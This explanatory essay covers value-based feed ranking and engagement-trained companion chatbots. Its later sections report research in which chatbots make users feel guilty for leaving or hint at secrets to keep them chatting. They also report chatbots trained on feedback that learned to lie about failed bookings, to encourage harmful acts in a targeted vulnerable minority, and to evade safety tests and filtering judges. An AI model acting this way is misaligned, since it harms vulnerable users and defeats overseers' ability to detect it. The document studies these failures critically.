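score = (weight₁ × strength of value₁ in the post) + (weight₂ × strength of value₂ in the post) + … for all 19 values

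Higher-scoring posts come first, and ties stay in X's order. Suppose the cook likes kindness and is tired of boasting. She sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders at zero. The posts and labels in this example are invented.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man takes soup to a sick neighbour | 4 | 0 | 4 − 0 | 4 |
| A prize-winning kitchen feeds 500 homeless people | 6 | 5 | 6 − 2.5 | 3.5 |
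| A chef wins a cooking contest | 0 | 6 | 0 − 3 | −3 |

The kitchen's post expresses the most caring but ranks second, because the prize lowers its score by 2.5 points. If she moved the achievement slider to −0.25, the post's score would rise to 4.75 and it would rank first.

The model gives a 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that attack it, so the sliders can't separate the two. Someone who turns up the tradition slider will see more posts celebrating tradition, but posts mocking it will rank no lower than unrelated ones. The system also only reorders posts that X's algorithm has already selected, so it can't recover anything that engagement ranking left out.

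### Whether people recognise the feed they asked for

The researchers tested the system on American X users in 2025. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side, each with 20 posts from a pool of about 270. One version kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had scored highly on in the survey. Participants said which feed contained more content reflecting that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, and 36.8% of participants were right in all four of their trials, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed.

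Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised a feed ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, compared with 62% for freedom of action and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others. The last result is no better than guessing, perhaps because a post that upsets nobody looks like an ordinary post.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders but, depending on their group, could adjust at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. They watched the feed change as they moved the sliders. They then saw four new pairs of feeds and tried to pick the feed in each pair that used their settings.

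| What set the ranking | Correct choices | Feeds truly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the survey | 76.1% | about 52% |
| One slider | 72.6% | about 45% |
| More than one slider | 61.5% | about 23% |

The last column roughly corrects for lucky guesses. It assumes that people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, and that half of them guessed right.

Recognition dropped when people adjusted a second value, but it did not fall significantly further even among people who changed many sliders. The evidence for the drop is moderate, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and the main test, which looked for a steady decline with each extra slider, found no clear effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to keep several values in mind at once. The feed may also become less distinctive, because posts can reach the top for different reasons.

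Some people who could use all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, but some who were limited to fewer complained that they had to leave out values they cared about.

### How far the new feeds differed from X's

The researchers also compared 188 value-ranked feeds, from the 47 people who could adjust every slider, with X's order for the same posts. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of posts and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

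tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If X had put the kitchen first, the contest second and the soup third, the two rankings would agree on one pair (the kitchen above the contest) and disagree on two, so tau would be (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

The average in the study was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from two unrelated lists. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. A few were fairly close to X's order, and others largely reversed it.

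Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion seems too strong, since sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a tau near zero. The tau value does show that the sliders change a feed greatly. In the new feeds, posts about the welfare of others gained more than posts about success and power, and posts about novelty and independence gained more than posts about tradition and security.

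People's slider settings also matched their survey answers only partly, with an average correlation of 0.39. The mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone can think it important to obey the law without wanting to read about it.

The larger limitation is that the researchers measured whether people could identify their feed and how much work the sliders were, but not whether people enjoyed the feed or benefited from it. The cook might correctly pick out a feed full of caring posts but find it dull, or feel worse after reading about 20 sick neighbours. Each participant also used the system in a single session, and the researchers call for a longer study of whether people would choose such a feed over their usual one.

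### What the platforms let users ask for

Meta's Dear Algo feature lets Threads users change their feeds for three days by writing "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Some users were already addressing posts to the algorithm before the feature existed, and Zuckerberg credited them with the idea, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

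Public requests require a person who wants fewer posts about dieting to tell everybody. In June 2026 Meta added Your Algo, which WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* describes as a personal setting that builds on Dear Algo. It is private and works by topic, according to the French report *Le réseau social Threads de Meta atteint les 500 millions d'utilisateurs*.

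Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows people the topics the system has inferred they like and lets them make changes. An Instagram essay in the Civic Tech Field Guide explains why this has only recently become practical. Ranking systems represent each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, but these numbers came without descriptions. A language model can now describe a cluster of posts in words, such as "men's fashion".

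Meta's Your Algorithm started on Instagram Reels in December 2025 and reached Facebook in October 2026, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. Facebook users can describe what they want in their own words, and the app may ask follow-up questions. Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session.

The table compares these controls with those on other platforms.

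| Platform and control | What a user can express | How |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Dear Algo | Topics | Public post that works for three days |
| Threads, Your Algo | Topics | Private setting |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics | List that the user can change |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics and types of content | Written request |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Broad subjects, such as travel or sport | Sliders for more or less |
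| YouTube | Dislike of a video or channel | "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" |
| X | Dislike of a post | "Not interested", or a switch to the Following feed |

Almost all of this steering is by topic, and topics are a poor substitute for values. For example, Meta's *User Control*, a guide to its settings, suggests that vegetarians could hide suggested posts containing words such as "meat" or "steak". If the vegan cook did this, she might miss a post called "Why I gave up meat" and still get a recipe for roast lamb. A written request could express a value, such as "fewer posts that humiliate people", but in March 2026 the same guide described Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter "interest topics".

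Engagement still affects what people see after they make a written request. Dear Algo runs alongside Threads' existing recommendation system, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. techyes' *Meta threads dear algo algorithm* advises people who want to keep seeing the new posts after the three days to interact with them. So the cook's written request for vegan recipes expires, while her angry reply to a post about vegan school lunches may keep shaping her feed. On X, predicted engagement determines which posts For You distributes, according to PPC Land's account of the code the company released in January 2026.

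Companies have a commercial reason to keep engagement in the formula. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for a long period, and in November 2021 they saw about 38% fewer posts a day (cited in *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025). A user control can also raise engagement. When Facebook made videos easier to save in 2025, it said that tailoring recommendations to people's saves had increased watch time (Tubefilter, 2025). As in the model of the two selves, longer viewing alone doesn't show that people got what they wanted.

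*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, an independent feed for Bluesky that lets users choose how much engagement affects ranking. One set of sliders controls how much of the feed comes from each source, such as accounts the user follows or posts those accounts have liked. Raising one source lowers the others, so users have to decide which matters most. Other sliders set how strongly the ranking favours posts that are engaging, constructive or political. A final step prevents any one author or topic from taking over the feed. The slider for constructive posts comes close to letting users steer the feed by their values, although MySky's designers still decide what counts as constructive.

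### Whether the controls work

The best-known test of feed controls is an audit of YouTube that the Mozilla Foundation published in 2022, with data from more than 22,000 volunteers. Mozilla gave them a button for rejecting videos, which sent YouTube a standard feedback signal, such as "Not interested", for some volunteers and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube replied that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. YouTube may have improved the controls since the audit.

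More recent reports from users are mixed. One person interviewed by El Malki and colleagues in 2025 could get a good feed on Twitter by pressing "not interested", but still saw politics on Bluesky after muting 30 keywords. Another had repeatedly asked Twitter for less of something and noticed no difference. These are anecdotes, and people can't easily tell what their feed would have shown if they hadn't pressed the button.

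El Malki and colleagues conducted the interviews to test Bonsai, a tool that builds a Bluesky feed from a written description. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, both of which the user can edit. It then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the description, and removes posts that score 0. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity each count towards the order of the posts.

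Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven other people judged a sample of posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant and 16% as irrelevant, and thought that 7% should have been excluded. This is a fairly good result for a prototype, but the judges couldn't know whether the instructions captured what the users wanted.

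The participants asked for more than topics. Fifteen of the feeds had instructions to filter something out, such as "outrage-farming content", and 12 had criteria for quality or engagement. One participant was relieved that likes and replies no longer counted as requests for more of the same. For people willing to write down what they want, this would reduce the problem of angry replies that Epstein and colleagues suspect on X. Some of the problem would remain, because Bonsai's popularity score still gives other people's replies twice the weight of their likes.

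Some participants found their preferences hard to put into words. One struggled to describe their sense of humour, and another couldn't define a type of promotional post they disliked. Several would rather have shown the system examples. Others knew what they wanted but felt uncomfortable writing it. One wanted to see less about a political conflict for their mental health, but felt this was wrong when the people living through it couldn't avoid it. Another disliked writing rules for what amounted to an echo chamber, though they admitted their ordinary feed was already one. Writing a request seems to make people consider their values in a way that scrolling doesn't.

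The main drawback was the effort required. Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and found it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. The participants had volunteered to use the tool for at least a week, so casual users would probably give up sooner.

One way to reduce the effort is to put the controls inside the feed. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) presents PILOT, a system that lets Bluesky users adjust their feed while they browse. The paper's user study suggests that PILOT increased people's sense of agency. That has some value in itself, but people can feel more in control of a feed even if it serves them no better than before.

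Public data on how many people use such controls are scarce. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, which is many for an independent tool but far fewer than the 500 million people who use Threads each month. Neither figure shows how many people ever change a setting. In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, El Malki told Princeton University that not everyone is ready to make the effort, so for many people the default ranking will matter more than any slider. Tools like Bonsai also need a network that gives outside developers access to its data, as Bluesky and Mastodon do. People on Facebook or X are mostly limited to the controls the company offers.

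## Companion chatbots trained for longer conversations

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in conversations that can last for months. Unlike a social media company, which ranks posts that other people wrote, a companion company influences every message its chatbot sends and can train the chatbot on whether people keep talking. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, was early to do this and unusually open about it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and reports tests on the app's users.

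### How Chai's chatbot picked its replies

Chai started with an existing language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The feedback came from users' behaviour. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a message from the chatbot, and labelled that message 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging) according to what the user did. They tried three rules:

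- **Continuation:** the message gets a 1 if the user wrote back. A stricter version requires two more messages from the user.
- **Retry:** the message gets a 0 if the user pressed the button for a different reply, and otherwise a 1.
- **Stars:** the message gets a 1 if the user gave it enough stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of messages.

They then trained a small language model as a reward model, which took the end of a conversation and predicted the probability of a 1. They did not change the chatbot's training. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

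Suppose the cook from the earlier examples tells her companion that she has to start dinner. The drafts and scores here are invented.

| Draft reply | Predicted chance that she writes back |
|---|---|
| Enjoy your pasta! Talk to you soon. | 20% |
| What are you making? | 60% |
| Do you have to leave already? | 65% |
| Wait, there's something I never told you. | 80% |

The app would send the last one, although nobody told the chatbot to keep her from leaving. Under the continuation rule, the chatbot's final message in every conversation gets a 0, even if it was a kind or useful goodbye. Training on heart reactions had the opposite side effect on Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye too often.

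### What Chai measured

According to the paper's abstract, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of new users who come back, by more than 30%. The 70% figure is doubtful because the largest increase in the detailed results is 54%, from a test that also switched to a better chatbot, and the text still has "X%" where some numbers should be. With the original chatbot, the largest increase was about 51%.

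The retention figure comes from an A/B test with groups of at least 10,000 new users, whom Chai followed for 30 days. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30% increase means that 13% did. The test compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
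| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. This may be because people press "retry" when a reply annoys them, and they are more likely to return to a chatbot that annoys them less, even if their conversations don't get longer. The star ratings fit this explanation. A reward model trained to find four-star messages had almost no effect on conversation length, while one trained to avoid messages with one or two stars increased it by about 10%. Four-star ratings also carried little information, because they made up 84% of all ratings.

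Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, but not user welfare. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. But people may also do this because they are hooked, as the model of the two selves shows.

The length measure also left out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. This makes statistical sense, but it excludes the users whose welfare is most in doubt. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. Chai had already divided new users into groups and followed them for a month, so a few survey questions at the end would have provided direct evidence on whether longer conversations benefited them.

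### When two measures of engagement disagree

Measures of engagement also conflicted for Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 users. Users with the most sessions tended to have shorter ones, and those with the longest sessions tended to have fewer. A company that used only one of these measures could therefore mistake a drop in engagement for a rise.

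This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that long sessions drive people away. Zo also remembered almost nothing between sessions, and Brinkman and Grudin point out that people who had confided in it discovered this a day later. Newer companions with better memories may not have the same problem.

The researchers also had judges sort users by apparent motive. The table shows averages for five of the groups. An exchange is one user message and Zo's reply.

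| Apparent motive | Sessions | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 | 224 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 | 188 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72 |
| Conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60 |
| Games and other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40 |

People who treated Zo as a friend or girlfriend had more and longer sessions than the other groups in the table, although they made up about 7% of interested users. Many in the friendship group seemed to be young people who complained of having no friends or being bullied, though the logs didn't include ages. A company that tunes its chatbot to its most engaged users may therefore be favouring what keeps some of its loneliest users talking. Trolls, who were mostly trying to make Zo say something offensive, also counted as more engaged than people who liked talking to it.

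### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye gives unusually clear feedback about what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. Two people judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

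| App | Manipulative responses |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues take the difference as support for the idea that a company's aims affect how its chatbot says goodbye. That is plausible, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had published a method for making conversations longer. Chai may have changed its method in the two years between the paper and the audit. The tactics could also come from the characters the chatbots play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a vampire written as possessive may refuse to let people leave. The researchers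 can't tell from the messages users receive whether a company planned the tactics.

Next, the researchers tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie, then send a farewell. Jessie responded with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these responses and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

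| Jessie's response | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that amounted to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one offered to return "after 8:00 pm". Others were annoyed and complained. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, while enjoyment didn't explain the effect of the messages. In a follow-up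 study, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

The hint is a problem for any company that relies on feedback. It kept people in the chat longest, and they were no more likely to say they would quit than people who read the neutral goodbye. An A/B test on engagement would favour it, and few users would complain. People did recognise it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but a company would have to ask users to find that out. The participants were paid and hadn't talked to Jessie before, so the experiment can't show how the same message affects someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

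### Whether heavy use harms people

An extra minute and a half does little harm by itself. The larger concern is how months of heavy use affect a person's life, which the Zo and Chai data don't measure. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people use for company.

The first study, reported in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), was observational. OpenAI's team used software to classify nearly 40 million interactions and compared some users' conversations with their survey answers. The survey covered 4,076 people, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds*. Emotional conversations were rare overall and made up a large share of use only for a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT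 a friend. Averages across all users would hide any harm to such a small group.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

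In the revised version of the paper, none of the randomly assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. OpenAI's post from March had described some differences, such as more loneliness but less dependence among people assigned personal conversations, and these now deserve little weight. The well-known finding that heavy users fared worse, whichever group they were in, is a correlation, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond what the trial required. The chatbot may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

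*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) covers 1,131 American adults who use the companion app Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average, while those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being. The two findings combine in a way that is easy to misread. For people with other main reasons, the statistical model gives intensity a coefficient of 0.30, so heavier use went with higher well-being. For people who mainly wanted companionship, it adds −0.31:

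0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Among companionship users, heavy users were about as well off as light users. They fell further behind other heavy users because heavier use was associated with higher well-being only among people who didn't use chatbots for companionship. "Intensity" also covers more than time, since the scale includes items such as whether people are proud of using chatbots. The negative pattern was clearer for personal disclosure. Companionship users who confided more in their chatbots reported lower well-being, and their conversations often concerned distress and sometimes suicidal thoughts.

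The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether low well-being or companion use came first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek a companion and confide in it. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, went further in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but establishing it would require an experiment or a study that follows people over time.

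*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a trial in which half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the others lived as usual. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant. But compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that the conversations sometimes prolonged rumination and left people less inclined to go out.

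This trial provides the strongest evidence of harm so far, because the comparison doesn't depend on who chose to use a chatbot. It also shows that ratings can miss harm, since people enjoyed conversations that on average left them worse off. However, a trial this large can detect very small changes. Many participants would also probably never have sought out a chatbot for personal conversations, so the effect could be different for people who do.

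### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas, who led the research on goodbyes, also ran experiments with colleagues in which companions reduced loneliness over a day and over a week, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The researchers think this was because people felt heard. Participants in the week-long study talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, so the result doesn't support making conversations as long as possible.

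Osmonbekov also mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, it's hard to know how much of the improvement the chatbot caused. But older people who live alone may have fewer opportunities to talk than the average French adult, so both results could be right.

In another experiment Osmonbekov describes, first-year students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an ideal friend or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the experiment, told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but can't replace people in building connections. However, someone has to organise the pairing of students, while a chatbot is always available.

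The correlations in the surveys could also arise without any harm, if lonely people simply use companions more. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but found no sign that this made up for the missing contacts. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for companionship seemed to make them lonelier later. If both are true, a company that rewards longer conversations would most affect people who are already lonely.

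None of these studies compared the welfare of people using companions trained for longer conversations with that of people using companions that weren't, so they can't separate any harm caused by the training from harm caused by talking to a chatbot at all.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most video game characters.

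Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material, and must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

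The version of SB 243 that Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, and the final text doesn't limit engagement rewards. It therefore doesn't stop a company from training a companion chatbot on whether users write back, as Chai did, or from letting the chatbot hint at a secret when a user says goodbye.

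The break reminder is the closest the law comes to addressing long conversations. In the two-selves model, a break helps people who are hooked and is a small inconvenience to others. But the reminder is only required every three hours, so most sessions will end before one appears if they are as short as Chai's were in 2022, and the law doesn't require reminders for adults.

The clause legislators removed would have been hard to apply, because almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages people to use it more. A rule about how chatbots respond to goodbyes would be narrower and easier to check. De Freitas and colleagues needed only four exchanges and a farewell to test an app, and their two judges agreed on nearly every response.

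## Experiments that train a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

Chai's tests showed that its chatbot kept people talking, but not whether it had learned to take advantage of anyone. A controlled experiment with real users could show this, but it would expose them to whatever the chatbot learned. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) avoided this risk by using language models to play the users.

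### How the training works

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot responds to many simulated users, each with a different opening message.
2. A second model imagines being the user and rates the responses from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
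4. The chatbot trains on these conversations, and the updated version starts the next round.

Out of 160 conversations, ten get a thumbs-up, ten get a thumbs-down and 140 have no effect. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), only needs a label of good or bad for each response, whereas the standard recipe for a reward model needs pairs of responses to compare. KTO therefore suits the votes that companies already collect.

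The chatbot's responses vary by chance, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. None of these steps involves telling it to manipulate anyone. The researchers got similar results, though more slowly, with a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues wrote about 128,000 opening situations with the help of an AI model, and divided them into four settings.

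| Setting | The simulated user | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but can't see that the booking system has failed | Good news | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
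| Advice | Is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | A good experience after taking the step | To play down the risks so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all conversations. The exceptions were some conversations in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In follow-up runs of the therapy setting, harmful responses to users who rewarded them reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Google's Gemma 2 models, one of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model, learned the same kinds of behaviour.

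Some of what the chatbot learned carried over to other tasks. A version trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about failed bookings, although its training had included no booking tasks.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before responding. It nearly always argued that the harmful response was good for the user, even though its training had never involved written reasoning. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive. The instructions pressed the chatbot very hard to justify itself, so the written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its responses. But a company that searched this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

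### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Most rated responsible advice highly, but a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the minority as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

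Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful responses, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. In one comparison, the chatbot twice received the same message from a man about losing his temper at work and at home, with the same history but different notes about him. When the notes described him as "independent", the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes. When they described him as "gullible", it blamed his staff and his wife.

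Some invented ratings show why the training leads there.

| User | Responsible response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Wants encouragement (2%) | 4 | 9 |
| Wants good advice (98%) | 8 | 2 |

A chatbot that treats all users alike does best by responding responsibly, which gets an average rating of 7.92, compared with 2.14 for the harmful response. One that can tell the two groups apart gets 9 from the 2% who want encouragement and 8 from everyone else, for an average of 8.02. The company's average rating would rise by 0.1, entirely from harming the 2%. With these numbers, the chatbot doesn't need to be certain which group a user is in, because the harmful response has the higher expected rating once the chance that the user wants encouragement is above 55%.

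The notes in this experiment almost announced who was susceptible. In further runs, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers made the clues harder to read:

- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the right people even faster. A note that someone is gullible may have made it more careful at first.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed after two.
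- When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with others.

Deleting a chatbot's memory of its users would therefore not fully protect them. However, half the users in these runs were susceptible, so the runs don't show whether a chatbot could find a 2% minority from weak clues.

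### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If a chatbot harms only 2% of its users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harm. Standard tests are even less likely to find the harmful behaviour, because their prompts don't contain the clues that trigger it.

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on their therapy chatbots. Two measure sycophancy. One tests how much a user's stated opinion changes the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions, and the other tests how much it changes the chatbot's feedback on a piece of work, such as a poem or an argument. In the third, the chatbot completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the test records the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

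| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 12% |
| All users reward harm | 0.21 | 0.31 | 18% |
| 2% of users reward harm | 0.13 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 4% |

The version that targeted 2% of its users looked about as safe as the original. The version with added safety data scored best, so a company comparing these scores before a launch would have picked it, even though it was still harmful in therapy conversations.

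### Safety data and a judge that filters conversations

To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed examples from public collections of safe and unsafe responses into the training data in each round. This helped little, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. The chatbot apparently learned to be safe on prompts like those in the collections, while the simulated users continued to reward other behaviour.

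They also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

The booking setting shows how a filter can backfire. If the cook from the earlier examples asks for a table while the booking system is down, the chatbot might respond in three ways. The ratings here are invented.

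| Response | User's rating | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The system is down, so I couldn't book. | 3 | Accept |
| Your table is booked for eight. | 9 | Reject |
| It gets noisy on Fridays. Why not cook at home? | 6 | Accept |

Lying to the cook about her booking works best for the chatbot unless there is a judge, in which case its best remaining option is to talk her out of going. She would discover a false booking when she arrived at the restaurant, but she might never realise that the chatbot had influenced her decision to stay at home. The chatbot in the experiment learned to do much the same. It told someone who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge missed this behaviour, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

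In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful after training only on borderline cases that the judge considered acceptable. This is probably because slightly encouraging responses got better ratings than cautious ones, so the chatbot became even more encouraging. If so, deleting the worst examples isn't enough, because the chatbot can still learn harmful behaviour from the rest.

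In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because as long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it lets a subtler one take its place. A listener asked whether a company could identify susceptible users and leave their votes out of training. Carroll thought the idea was interesting, since the trained chatbot could in effect already identify them, but the team hadn't tried it.

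### Whether the simulated users are realistic

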